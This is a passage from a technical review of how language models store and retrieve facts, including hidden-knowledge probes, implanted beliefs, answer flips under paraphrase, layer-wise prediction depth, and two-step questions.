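$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

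An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is right. An internal score can also use activations. Gekhman and colleagues used a probe that reads the model's vector after it has processed both the question and a proposed answer. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher *K* than every external one.

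One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. They compared each of two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with four incorrect ones, making eight pairs. When they ranked the answers by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would generate them, "BMW" came first and "Volvo Buses" last. Three of the eight pairs were in the right order, so *K* was 0.375. Asking the model to judge the answers gave 0.625. The probe ranked both correct answers above all the others, so *K* was 1.

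Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the internal score was on average 40% higher than the best external one. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Gekhman and colleagues also sampled 1,000 answers to every question. In 9% of the questions, the reference answer never appeared among the samples, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer when the researchers added it to the list. The share fell to 7.2% when they also required that no other correct wording had appeared and that the answer's probability was under 1%.

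"Hidden knowledge" is a strong name for what the probe found. For the Volvo question, it gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465 of being correct. That was the highest score on the list, but taken alone it suggests the answer was more likely wrong than right. The probe was also given the answer to score, and recognising a right answer is easier than recalling one. Some right answers could also have ranked first by luck, since a random ranking of one right answer and nine wrong ones puts the right one first a tenth of the time. But luck can't explain why the probe beat the external scores for all three models and all four types of question.

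These answers complicate the idea that knowledge is either firm or weak. Gao's count could put some of them in the "final / never" group, along with answers the model has no information about. *Inside-Out* defines *K* as an average over all wordings of a question, but its experiment used only one wording per question because of the cost. The experiment can't show whether a different wording would have led the model to give the hidden answer.

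Later training can make answers disappear in a similar way. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts in a row through repeated statements, then looked at earlier facts on which it now failed every question. The probability of the sentence stating the fact was still well above its original level, and in the median case 69% of the increase in its log-probability remained. More than two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later, so the newer facts seem to have displaced the older ones in the answers without fully erasing them. The evidence is indirect because it rests on the probability of one sentence per fact, and nobody showed that the model could still be brought to answer correctly.

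### Facts that withstand an argument

Slocum and colleagues examined whether implanted facts behave like facts a model learned in its original training. They call this belief depth and measure it by how widely a model applies the fact, how well the fact withstands scrutiny, and how closely its internal representation resembles that of true statements. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, from plausible claims about recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity.

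Besides prompting, they tried two ways of changing the weights. The first, AlphaEdit, makes targeted edits to particular parts of the model. The second trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the false fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

| Method | Use in related tasks | Under challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | Usually applies the fact | Often abandons it |
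| Targeted edits | Mostly fails to apply it | Mostly fails to maintain it |
| Synthetic documents | Usually applies the fact | Usually keeps it, unless it contradicts basic knowledge |

The tests of wide use went well beyond rewording. For the cake temperature, the model had to write an oven program, describe safety rules for a bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Targeted edits often changed one aspect of the fact but not the rest. Training on documents worked much better. Slocum and colleagues found that the documents' diversity was a main reason, since models trained on paraphrases of a single description used the fact less widely. This agrees with the biography results, though the model here was much larger and had to override what it already knew.

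The document-trained models also tended to keep plausible false beliefs when challenged. Telling them that their training had included something false and asking them to answer from first principles lowered their belief only slightly. Four rounds of argument with another model usually didn't change their answers either. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, more time to reason made almost no difference. In one response, the model gave 350°F as the common advice but still chose 450°F.

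The internal measurements only partly matched this behaviour. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones classified most implanted facts as true, whether they came from documents or only from a prompt, even though the model abandoned the prompted facts under pressure. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model to pick out implanted falsehoods, identified most of them, but not the most plausible ones implanted through documents. Slocum and colleagues point out that the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve the facts this probe identifies. The probe may have picked up on quirks of the synthetic documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

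The law of gravity example shows most clearly that a model can use a claim widely and still reject it when challenged. After document training, the model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find what was false in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as the error. That request told the model that the text contained a mistake, so the model was reacting to new information. Reordering the words of a question adds no new information, so a model that then stops answering " Paris" is reacting only to the wording.

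## Measuring whether an answer survives rephrasing

To test whether late answers are more fragile, researchers must count how often an answer changes when only the question's wording changes. The count depends heavily on which rewordings they allow and how many the answer must survive.

### What may change and what must stay fixed

Researchers can rephrase "Which city is the capital of France?" in several ways:

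| What changes | Rephrased version |
|---|---|
| Synonyms | Which city is the capital of the French Republic? |
| Syntax | France has which city as its capital? |
| Question or statement to complete | The capital of France is |
| Answer format | Which city is the capital of France? A. Lyon, B. Paris, C. Nice, D. Lille |
| Option order | Which city is the capital of France? A. Paris, B. Nice, C. Lille, D. Lyon |

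The fact being asked about, the information supplied, the correct answer and the scoring must stay the same across wordings. If "Paris, France" counts as correct for one wording, it must count for all of them.

The last two changes affect more than the wording. Once "Paris" is among the options, the model can recognise it instead of recalling it. A model that tends to pick option A may give a different answer when the order of the options changes. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) separated the effect of option order from that of wording by asking each version of a question with the options in eight different orders.

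Replacing a phrase with an apparent synonym can change a question's meaning. The answer to "Which city is the capital of the Netherlands?" is Amsterdam, but the answer to "Which city is the seat of the Dutch government?" is The Hague. A study that treats these questions as equivalent would record a flip when a model answers both correctly. The same substitution is harmless for France, where both answers are Paris, so a researcher has to check it for each country.

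A rewording can also keep the answer but require more knowledge. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, described things in exam questions indirectly instead of naming them, much like asking for the capital of "the country whose revolution began in 1789". A wrong answer to such a question may just mean that the model didn't identify the country. Across six models, average accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points on the indirect versions and by 5.1 on ordinary paraphrases, but with only 100 questions, that difference is too small to interpret.

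### Three measures of stability

Consistency is the share of questions for which the model gives the same answer to every wording, right or wrong. The claim about late answers concerns answers that start out right, so the flip rate is more relevant. Let $c_0$ be 1 if the model answers the original question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $c_1, \dots, c_K$ record the same for *K* rewordings. With # standing for the number of questions that meet a condition,

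$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\#(c_0 = 1 \text{ and } c_1 = 0)}{\#(c_0 = 1)}$$

$$\text{worst-case rate} = \frac{\#(c_0 = 1 \text{ and at least one of } c_1, \dots, c_K = 0)}{\#(c_0 = 1)}$$

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder flip rate, based on the majority result across the rewordings. Suppose a model answers "Paris" to the original question and to four of five rewordings, but "Lyon" to the fifth. The majority measure doesn't count this as a flip, but the worst-case measure counts it as a failure. Testing one rewording at random would have a one in five chance of showing a flip.

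The choice makes a large difference. Faghih and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 11.3% of its correct answers flipped by majority. But the model answered 38.3% of the original questions correctly and only 25.0% correctly in every wording, so about 35% of its correct answers failed at least once, including cases where the model declined to answer.

The worst-case rate also rises with the number of rewordings. If a model fails on 10% of rewordings and failures are independent, its chance of passing all five of a set is $0.9^5$, or 59%, so the worst-case rate is 41%. Real failures aren't independent, because rewording causes failures on some questions much more often than on others.

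### How often answers change

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to write paraphrases that cause errors. Training first rewarded the model for preserving a question's meaning and varying its wording, and later also for paraphrases that Qwen2.5-3B got wrong after answering the original question correctly. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether each paraphrase was equivalent to the original, and only equivalent ones could count as failures.

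The table gives results on SimpleQuestions, a dataset of questions about single facts. The last column is the worst-case rate that the one-paraphrase rate would imply if failures were independent.

| Model | Correct on original | Failed with one paraphrase | Failed on at least one of five | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.9% | 9.9% | 26.0% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.1% | 36.8% | 73.7% | 90% |
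| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.4% | 39.8% | 51.4% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.3% | 40.1% | 86.7% | 92% |

GPT-5's worst-case rate is well below 41%, so its failures cluster on certain questions. The figures would fit if 70% of its correct answers never failed and the other 30% each failed on a third of their paraphrases, but other splits would fit too. DeepSeek-V3 had a slightly higher flip rate than Qwen2.5-7B but a much lower worst-case rate, as if about half of its correct answers failed on most paraphrases and the rest on almost none.

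This clustering matters for the claim about late answers because, if every correct answer were equally likely to fail, no property of an answer, including its emergence layer, could predict which ones would fail.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, used ordinary paraphrases on a much larger scale. They gave 34 models about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and five paraphrases, and kept the options in the same order. On average, 70% to 85% of questions received the same answer in all six wordings. Most models lost some accuracy on the paraphrases, but their ranking hardly changed.

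A model can give the same wrong answer each time a question is rephrased. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, but among larger models they tended to be more accurate. Six of the 34 models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, all between 22% and 27%, as expected if each always chose the same option number. Such a model would be perfectly consistent regardless of the question. If that is what happened, leaving these six out would lower the range of average consistency to roughly 64% to 82%.

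Lunardi and colleagues also found that consistency fell steadily as they added paraphrases, which they took as a sign that rewording confuses the models. But adding a wording can never increase the share of questions that a model answers the same way in every wording, so consistency over six wordings can't be compared directly with consistency over three.

### What else can look like a wording effect

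Yu and colleagues' figures don't measure how often an ordinary user's rewording would cause an error, because the researchers asked the paraphrasing model for confusing patterns and suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. On TruthfulQA, training the paraphrasing model raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers that its paraphrases flipped from 30.3% to 45.5%. Part of that increase may have come from more paraphrases passing the equivalence check (87%, up from 65%) rather than from harder paraphrases, since a rejected paraphrase can't count as a flip.

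Dividing by these pass rates gives flip rates of about 52% and 47%, so most of the increase came from producing more valid paraphrases. The same calculation for Llama-3.1-8B gives 63% and 53%, so training had a larger effect on that model. Both calculations are rough because the pass rates cover all TruthfulQA questions, including those the models got wrong.

Errors by the judge can matter even more for a strong model. Human annotators accepted 83% of the trained model's paraphrases for a sample of 100 TruthfulQA questions, about four percentage points fewer than the judge accepted overall. At those rates, at least one in twenty accepted paraphrases would fail the human check. That many errors would hardly affect a flip rate of 45.5%, but GPT-5's rate on TruthfulQA was only 6.2%, and faulty paraphrases could account for much of it. However, a faulty paraphrase would contribute only if it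 changed the correct answer or misled the model, and many wouldn't. The worst-case rate magnifies the problem, since five paraphrases with a 5% error rate have a 23% chance of including at least one that is faulty.

Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases more thoroughly, using a judge model and a second model trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another. People also reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. In a stricter test on school maths problems, a second judge also had to accept each paraphrase. The share of problems on which a model's original and majority results differed then halved for GPT-4.1-mini, from 2.7% to 1.35%, but barely changed for Llama-3 8B, from 13.7% to 13.1%. This fits the idea that faulty paraphrases account for more of a strong model's apparent failures.

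An answer can flip without any change of wording, because language models often choose each token at random according to its probability. If a model answers "Paris" 90% of the time in both wordings, 10% of its initially correct answers will flip even though the wording has no effect. Yu and colleagues and Faghih and colleagues avoided this by making the models' answers deterministic. But deterministic answers don't show when two options are nearly tied. If "Paris" has a probability of 51% and "Lyon" 49%, the model always answers "Paris" until a small change to the prompt reverses their order. Randomly sampling many answers to the original wording would reveal the near-tie.

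A strict threshold can also make small random errors look like a wording effect. Choi kept questions for which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered one or two of three wordings correctly in all eight option orders. About 24% of the general-knowledge questions met this condition. But a model with a 95% chance of being right in each order, independently of the wording, would get all eight right only 66% of the time, and 67% of questions would meet Choi's condition even if wording had no effect.

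Lucky guesses also inflate the flip rate. If a model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly in every wording and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others in any given wording, it will get about 28 right at first, eight of them by luck. On a second wording, it will lose about seven of those eight, for a flip rate of 26%, even though it still gets the original 20 right. It will also gain about seven new lucky answers, so its accuracy will stay about the same.

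GPT-4.1's gains and losses on SimpleQA also balanced. Scored by majority, it lost 11.3% of its correct answers and got 7.2% of its wrong ones right, so its accuracy stayed almost unchanged at 38.4%. This doesn't prove that luck was responsible, since the same balance would arise if each wording suited some facts better than others. But a larger share of weaker models' correct answers are probably lucky, so part of the gap between Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5 may reflect guessing.

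### Does one correct answer show latent knowledge?

GPT-4.1 answered 49.2% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in at least one wording, about 11 percentage points more than with the original wordings alone. Faghih and colleagues interpret the difference as latent knowledge, which the model has but can't reliably retrieve. They argue that luck is an unlikely explanation because an open question has so many possible answers that a random guess would rarely be right.

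Models make educated guesses. One that doesn't know a country's capital may name its largest city, which is often right. If each guess had a 10% chance of being correct, independent guesses on six wordings would produce at least one correct answer 47% of the time. For random guesses on a four-option question, the figure would be 82%. A paraphrase can also reveal the answer. Choi showed the paraphrasing models the correct answer along with the question, so their paraphrases could contain accidental hints.

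On SimpleQA, blind guessing seems to succeed much less often. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, answered 78% of the original questions incorrectly when it reasoned before answering, and declined only 21%. So it guessed freely, but it got at least one rewording right for only 4.0% of the questions it had first missed. For GPT-4.1, the figure was 20.4%. GPT-4.1 probably had some relevant knowledge in many of these cases, but it may not have known the fact. Knowing a scientist's field and nationality, for instance, makes it easier to guess which prize the scientist won. One correct answer among several wordings is also weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the probe results Gekhman and colleagues used.

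If a model has the knowledge, it should be possible to use it without already knowing the answer. Taking the majority result across the rewordings barely improved GPT-4.1's score, so the extra correct answers mostly appeared in only a minority of a question's rewordings. Faghih and colleagues also asked models to paraphrase each question themselves before answering. Six of seven models gave more correct answers, but for five of those six, wrong answers increased far more. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%, mainly because it declined less often. Only GPT-4.1 gained more correct answers than wrong ones, and its improvement was 2.4 percentage points.

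Training gives better evidence that the model already had some of the knowledge. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on paraphrased SimpleQuestions questions with their correct answers, then tested it on up to eight paraphrases of each question in a separate test set. The share of questions it answered correctly in every paraphrase rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. Since the training used other questions, the model probably already knew many of the answers it now gave consistently. The fall in the second figure suggests that some of its occasional correct answers had been luck. Fine-tuning may also have taught the model what kinds of answers SimpleQuestions expects. On PopQA, which Yu and colleagues didn't use for training, the share correct in every paraphrase rose by less, from 3.8% to 8.1%.

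## Why an answer that settles late might be fragile

The argument that late answers are more likely to fail when someone rewords the question has three premises:

1. Answers that settle late have smaller final margins.
2. They depend on fewer layers.
3. Rewording disturbs that margin or those layers.

The argument needs the third premise and at least one of the first two. Suppose " Paris" becomes the top prediction only at layer 31 of 32. It might lead " Lyon" by so little that a small disturbance reverses their order. Or its lead might be large but come almost entirely from one layer, and disappear if that layer responds differently to the new wording. An answer can have either weakness without the other. Researchers can test for both without rewording the prompt, by measuring margins and damaging layers. To test the third premise, they need to measure what happens inside the model when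 the wording changes.

### Prediction depth in image classifiers

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) proposed prediction depth in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* as a measure of how hard an image is for an image-recognition network. They used the training images to read the intermediate layers, because they had no vocabulary to read them with. At each layer, they found the 30 training images whose activations were closest to those of the test image and took the most common label among them as the readout. An image's prediction depth was the earliest layer at which the readout matched the network's final answer and continued to match it in every later layer.

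The network settled on an answer early for typical images, such as small garden birds, and late for confusing or mislabelled images and those it had taken longer to learn.

To measure consistency, Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks, each on a random 90% of the data, and compared their answers for images left out of the training. When an image settled early, nearly all the networks agreed about it. When it settled late, the answer often depended on which images a network had trained on and on its random starting weights. Early answers were also right more often. But the study compared separately trained networks on the same image, and rewording a question is more like showing one network an altered image.

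The results on margins are more relevant. The correlation between prediction depth and output margin was −0.70, so images that settled late tended to have smaller margins. Baldock and colleagues also estimated the size of the smallest pixel change that would change the network's answer, and its correlation with depth was −0.69. This second result is only partly new evidence, because the estimate is itself a difference between logits divided by how quickly that difference changes with the pixels. The estimate also concerns the most damaging change possible, while people who reword a question usually aren't trying to cause an error.

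Baldock and colleagues also trained a network with a loss that doesn't reward large margins. The average margin was 0.0002, compared with 16 under ordinary training, and the votes on the training images became accurate only in the last layers. The two training methods differed in other ways too, and the researchers acknowledge that many unknown factors may have contributed. Because they changed the loss at the network's output and late settling followed, the experiment gives little reason to think that settling late makes a margin small.

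Settling early didn't guarantee a right answer either. Birds in flight against a blue sky could settle early as airplanes.

### What carries over to language models

Baldock and colleagues expected the same results outside image classification but did not test this. The results may not carry over to language models, which choose from tens of thousands of tokens rather than a small number of labels for a whole picture. A language model's answer can also appear late because attention brought it to the last position late, or because a common word like "the" ranked above it in earlier layers.

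In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues tested one of the image results on Pythia-12B. Using 143 saved versions of the model, they found when in training its answer to each question stopped changing. With the tuned lens, answers that settled later in training also tended to settle at later layers on all 11 tasks, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.66. With the logit lens, the correlation was negative on two tasks.

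This result is weak evidence that late answers are less firmly known, because the test included wrong answers. On LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions, the correlation was 0.50 even though the model was right only 21.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Depth is unlikely to have measured how firmly the model knew the right answers there. Belrose and colleagues also didn't compare depth with margins or reword the questions.

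The closest evidence on margins comes from a study of reading, *The Depth of a Prediction*. Riccio and Maturo (2026) tracked the surprisal of about 82,000 words through the layers of ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so improbable words have high surprisal. For each word they calculated a resolution depth, the average relative depth at which its surprisal changed, weighted by the size of each change.

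In language models, words that resolved later tended to end with a lower probability. The correlation between depth and surprisal was positive in 79 of 80 combinations of text and model, but it never exceeded 0.44, so many late words must still end with a high probability. Surprisal is also only a rough guide to the margin. A word with a probability of 40% has a large margin if no other word is above 5%, but a negative margin if another word has 50%.

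### If only the margin matters

Suppose that rewording a question shifts the answer's margin *M* by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The answer flips if the shift takes the margin below zero, which happens with probability

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{M}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 1.5, an answer with a margin of 3 flips about 2% of the time, and one with a margin of 1 flips about 25% of the time. If the shifts for different rewordings are independent, five rewordings will flip the first answer at least once in 11% of cases and the second in 77%. Differences in margin could therefore explain why failures cluster on certain questions, as they did in the tests by Yu and colleagues.

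Late answers could flip more often because more of them have small margins, even though the formula doesn't include the layer at which an answer settled. Suppose 80% of early answers have a margin of 3 and the other 20% have a margin of 1, while late answers are split equally between the two. About 7% of early answers and 14% of late answers will then flip, but early and late answers with the same margin will flip at the same rate. Researchers could therefore find that late answers flip twice as often when the final logits already account for the whole difference. To show that depth itself matters, they have to compare early and late answers with equal margins.

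Small margins and late settling can also go together simply because of arithmetic. If an answer's margin rises steadily from −6 at the bottom of the network to 3 at the top, it crosses zero 67% of the way up. If it rises from −6 to 1, it crosses at 86%. But the rise needn't be steady. An answer can settle very late and still be very safe if its margin jumps from −4 to 8 in the last two layers.

Depth would matter if rewording shifted late answers more. With σ = 3 instead of 1.5, an answer with a margin of 3 would flip 16% of the time instead of 2%. The second premise is a reason to expect this. Suppose a margin of 3 comes from a single layer, and rewording changes that layer's contribution with a standard deviation of half its size, so σ is 1.5. If nine layers instead contribute a third of a point each, with independent changes of the same relative size, the changes largely cancel. σ is then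 only 0.5, and the answer would almost never flip. Independence is doubtful, however, because later layers take earlier layers' output as input, so a single disturbance can affect all nine.

### Do late answers depend on fewer layers?

In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) studied how 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters arrive at right answers, and which of those answers survive damage to the weights. The main test used 278 pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail that reverses the answer, such as a negation. In an invented example, one prompt contains "The sign permits parking" and the other contains "The sign forbids parking", each followed by the same question, to be answered with " yes" or " no".

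At each layer, Deng measured how far one answer led the other in the first prompt, then subtracted its lead in the second. This removes any general preference for " yes". Suppose that at the final layer " yes" leads by 4 when the sign permits parking and trails by 3 when it forbids it. The difference is 7, in the right direction. At a middle layer, " yes" might lead by 2 in the first prompt and by 2.5 in the second. The difference is then −0.5, so the prohibition has made " yes" slightly more likely, even though the model would seem to have the right answer already if we looked only at the first prompt.

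On many pairs, the middle layers leaned towards the wrong answer and later layers corrected it, so the models were right on at least 97% of pairs. Deng calls the largest lean towards the wrong answer the wrong-dip.

To check whether the logit lens had caused the lean, Deng moved middle-layer vectors into a neutral prompt and let the remaining layers run. The models then tended to produce the wrong token. The size of the dip depended heavily on the method: in Llama, it was 0.72 with the logit lens but only 0.023 with this form of patching. Training a model to follow instructions made the dip larger in Mistral-7B and in Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters, but slightly smaller in Llama-3-8B.

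Deng then damaged the models in several ways and recorded which answers flipped. The dips came from the undamaged models.

| Damage | Did answers with larger dips flip more often? |
|---|---|
| Simplifying the MLP weights in late layers | Yes, 3 to 7 times as often |
| Removing late layers entirely | Yes |
| Simplifying the MLP weights in middle layers | Not clearly on the main test, but yes on a second task |
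| Removing half of the MLP channels in middle layers | Yes |
| Quantisation, which stores all weights less precisely | No |

In a gentler version of the second test, Deng kept the last 15% of layers but cancelled what they added to the residual stream. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 98% to 95%. Among the third of items with the largest dips, 11.0% of answers flipped, compared with none among the third with the smallest. On the second task, which asked who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%. So some answers depend on the last layers much more than others, though about 70% stayed the same even in the group with the most flips.

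This is weaker than the second premise. The dip measures how strongly a model favored a wrong answer, not the layer at which its answer settled, so an answer could dip sharply at 40% of the depth and recover by 50%. In some tests, damage to the middle layers also affected answers with large dips more than others. It seems safer to conclude that an answer is vulnerable to the loss of layers if the model strongly favored a wrong answer before reaching it. Whether an answer that simply settles late is equally vulnerable remains open.

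The fine-tuning results are also hard to explain by the dip alone. Deng trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B on right answers only, and another with an added penalty when its middle layers favoured the wrong answer. Both scored at least 99.6% on 240 new items. After Deng simplified the weights in the middle layers, the version trained with the penalty scored 94.3% and the other 87.2%, averaged over three training runs. The difference was statistically significant in two of the three runs.

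Training on answers alone increased the model's dip from 0.230 to 0.378, yet the trained model withstood the damage much better than the untrained one (87.2% compared with 69.6%). This is the opposite of what we would expect if larger dips made answers fragile. The training may also have widened the final margins, which could explain the result.

Deng repeated the damage tests on short written scenarios. When the models chose between options A and B by generating text, answers with large dips flipped somewhat more often (50% compared with 36%), but the difference could easily have been chance. The contrast was clearer when Deng compared the probabilities of the full option phrases. With its late layers weakened, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer on 48% of items with large dips and on none with small ones. A second set of scenarios gave similar results for Qwen2.5-7B and less certain ones for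 Llama-3-8B.

When the damaged models had to write their answers, up to 100% of the answers flipped, and the dip didn't predict which ones would flip. This agrees with Song and colleagues' finding that a model may need its late layers to write out an answer, even if it can pick that answer from a list without them.

### Damaging weights is not rewording a prompt

Removing a layer deletes a step of the computation, whereas rewording the prompt changes only the input, and the late layers can still respond to it normally. An answer that depends heavily on two late layers could therefore survive rewording if those layers work equally well for every version of the prompt.

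Deng tested this more directly by changing the text before the question. In a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, the correlation between an item's dip and how often its answer flipped was about 0.08. Across 12 models, those with larger dips tended to flip less (a correlation of −0.58). Deng concludes that the dip doesn't measure sensitivity to surface changes. The test isn't decisive, because a changed introduction isn't a paraphrase of the question and the item-level figure comes from the smallest model. Still, a method that could predict which answers would fail when late layers were damaged was almost no help in predicting which would flip when the prompt changed.

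Quantisation may be a better comparison because it disturbs all the layers slightly, as a new wording does from the first layer on. The final margin predicted moderately well which answers would flip under quantisation, with correlations of −0.30 to −0.35, while the dip's correlations were at most 0.12. If rewording acts in a similar way, the margin should again be the better predictor. This is only an analogy, though, because quantisation errors are unrelated to the meaning of the question, and the effects of a new wording might not be.

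### Other reasons for late, fragile answers

Even if late answers do fail more often when the question is reworded, a third factor, such as the rarity of the fact, could cause both the lateness and the failures. If a fact appeared only a few times in training, the model may have learned it weakly, so the answer may have a small margin, settle late and depend on a familiar phrasing. Late settling would then be a symptom of weak knowledge in these cases, but an unreliable sign of it in general if common facts can settle late too.

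Riccio and Maturo provide some evidence on this from single words. Among words with similar final surprisal, those that resolved late were more frequent than those that resolved early in 65 of 80 combinations of text and model, and shorter in 74. In one text, the most common late words of middling surprisal included "and", "in" and "a". So late words aren't usually rare once their final probability is taken into account. But the answer to a question about a rare fact can be a common word, so this doesn't rule out rarity as an explanation for factual answers.

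A hard or ambiguous question may also have two defensible answers whose logits stay close through many layers, and a small change in emphasis could then favour either one. The same can happen with two wordings of one correct answer. If " UK" barely leads " Britain", a rephrased question could easily reverse their order, and the answer would still be correct. A study should therefore add the probabilities of equivalent answers before measuring margins or counting flips.

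The number of tokens in the answer also matters. Gupta and colleagues found that even when the model is right, the first token of a long answer tends to appear later than a single-token answer. Longer answers also give the model more chances to make a mistake. A researcher who compares early and late answers without separating them by length could therefore mistake an effect of length for an effect of depth.

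### Two-step questions

Some answers are late because the model has to work out something else first. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model would normally identify John Lennon, the bridge entity, and then recall his spouse, Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 such prompts and removed those that a model could complete with part of the question missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is".

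To find where each name became available, they moved vectors into a second prompt that led the model to describe the entity each vector represented. For prompts that Llama 3 8B completed correctly, the bridge entity became readable at the end of "Imagine" around layer 9 of 32 on average, and the final answer became readable at the last token around layer 14.

They repeated the measurements on prompts that the model got wrong even though it could answer each step separately. Both names, when they could be found, appeared about three layers later. Both steps came later on failed prompts in four of the six models, but not in Llama 2 13B or Pythia 6.9B.

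Biran and colleagues suggest that the second step sometimes begins too late, in layers that no longer contain the fact it needs. They tested this by copying a vector from a later layer into an earlier one, which gave the model a second pass through the layers in between. For 32% to 66% of the failed prompts, depending on the model and the token, at least one of these copies produced the right answer. A 32-layer model allows about 500 pairs of layers, so luck may account for some of the successes. The technique works only if one picks the right layers, and Biran and colleagues don't present it as a practical method.

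In these cases, the model could state both facts separately but failed to combine them within a limited number of layers. The failures still resemble what the claim about late answers predicts, because the answer is late and wrong.

Rewording can create this situation if it describes something instead of naming it, as in the indirect exam questions that Reddy M and Karmakar wrote. The added step of identifying what is described may make the answer settle later and fail more often. A study that includes such rewordings might find a link between late answers and failures even if every simple paraphrase were harmless.

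But the layer where an answer appears doesn't reliably indicate how many steps the question requires. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on questions with two to four steps that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. The final answer first became readable at the last token around layer 10 for two-step questions, around layer 5 for three-step questions, and around layer 4 for four-step questions. In the four-step questions, the final answer became readable there before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject. This reversal didn't occur in two-step questions, so the result doesn't contradict Biran and colleagues on the cases they studied.

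Liu and colleagues think models can recall likely final answers, by something like intuition, before working through the steps. If they are right, an early answer to a complicated question may be little more than an educated guess. Readouts from such early layers are noisy, but the reversal for four-step questions in Llama 3 8B remained after Liu and colleagues filtered out doubtful cases.

### Answers that are late and reliable

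A model can also reach an answer late by a general procedure that works well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. The training data included every fact and two-step questions built from some of them. The model had identified the bridge entity, which links the two steps, by layer 5, and the probability of the final answer rose only after that.

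After enough training, the model answered new two-step questions perfectly when both facts had appeared in other two-step questions. Its late layers had learned a procedure that worked on new combinations of facts. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the vector for the bridge entity with one that the model had produced for the same entity from a different fact, the model gave the right answer more often as training went on. In the earlier example, the late layers would give Lennon's spouse whether the question had called him the performer of "Imagine" or described him in some other way. So an answer that can't appear before the last few layers can still have a kind of robustness to wording.

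The same layers failed when the second fact had appeared in training only by itself. The model could state that fact when asked directly, but the lower layers retrieved it, and the upper ones had learned only to turn the result into an output. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, so that the same weights handled both steps, the model succeeded on these questions too. The reliability of a late answer thus depended on what its layers had learned to do. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports a remedy that does not change the architecture but adds training examples that map the bridge entity to itself.

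In longer reasoning, late settling can even be a good sign. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counted the tokens in a model's written reasoning that came close to their final prediction only in roughly the last 15% of the layers. It tested eight versions of reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Responses with a larger share of these late tokens were more often correct. The correlation averaged 0.69 and was positive in 30 of 32 combinations of model and test.

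Chen and colleagues sorted the responses into five groups and correlated the group averages, which makes the correlation look stronger than it would for individual responses. It also describes whole responses, so it can't show that a late token is more likely to be right than an early one. In one example, words like "and" and "is" settled early, while the results of calculations and the final answer settled late. A response with many late tokens may simply contain more calculation and less filler.

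The final answer in that example, "13", settled late when the model first produced it and became readable at earlier layers when the model repeated it. By then the number was already in the text, and the model could probably copy it instead of working it out again.

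## What changes inside the model when rewording changes the answer

The argument against late answers holds only if rewording a question disturbs either the answers' margins or the layers that produce them. Researchers can look for such changes by comparing a model's internal states under two wordings of the same question.

A brief search found no study that tests whether rewording breaks late-emerging correct answers more often than early ones of equal margin and difficulty. Perhaps the closest is *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, which found that wrong answers settle slightly later than right ones. But getting a question wrong in its original wording is different from losing a right answer when the wording changes. Other studies compare what happens inside the model under two wordings, but they don't sort the answers by the layer where they emerge.

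### Early divergence in maths problems

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) made small changes to 677 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. They replaced the characters' names in 341 problems and changed the format of the numbers in the other 336, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars".

They also applied the logit lens to both versions and recorded the first divergence layer, the earliest layer at which the two versions had different top tokens.

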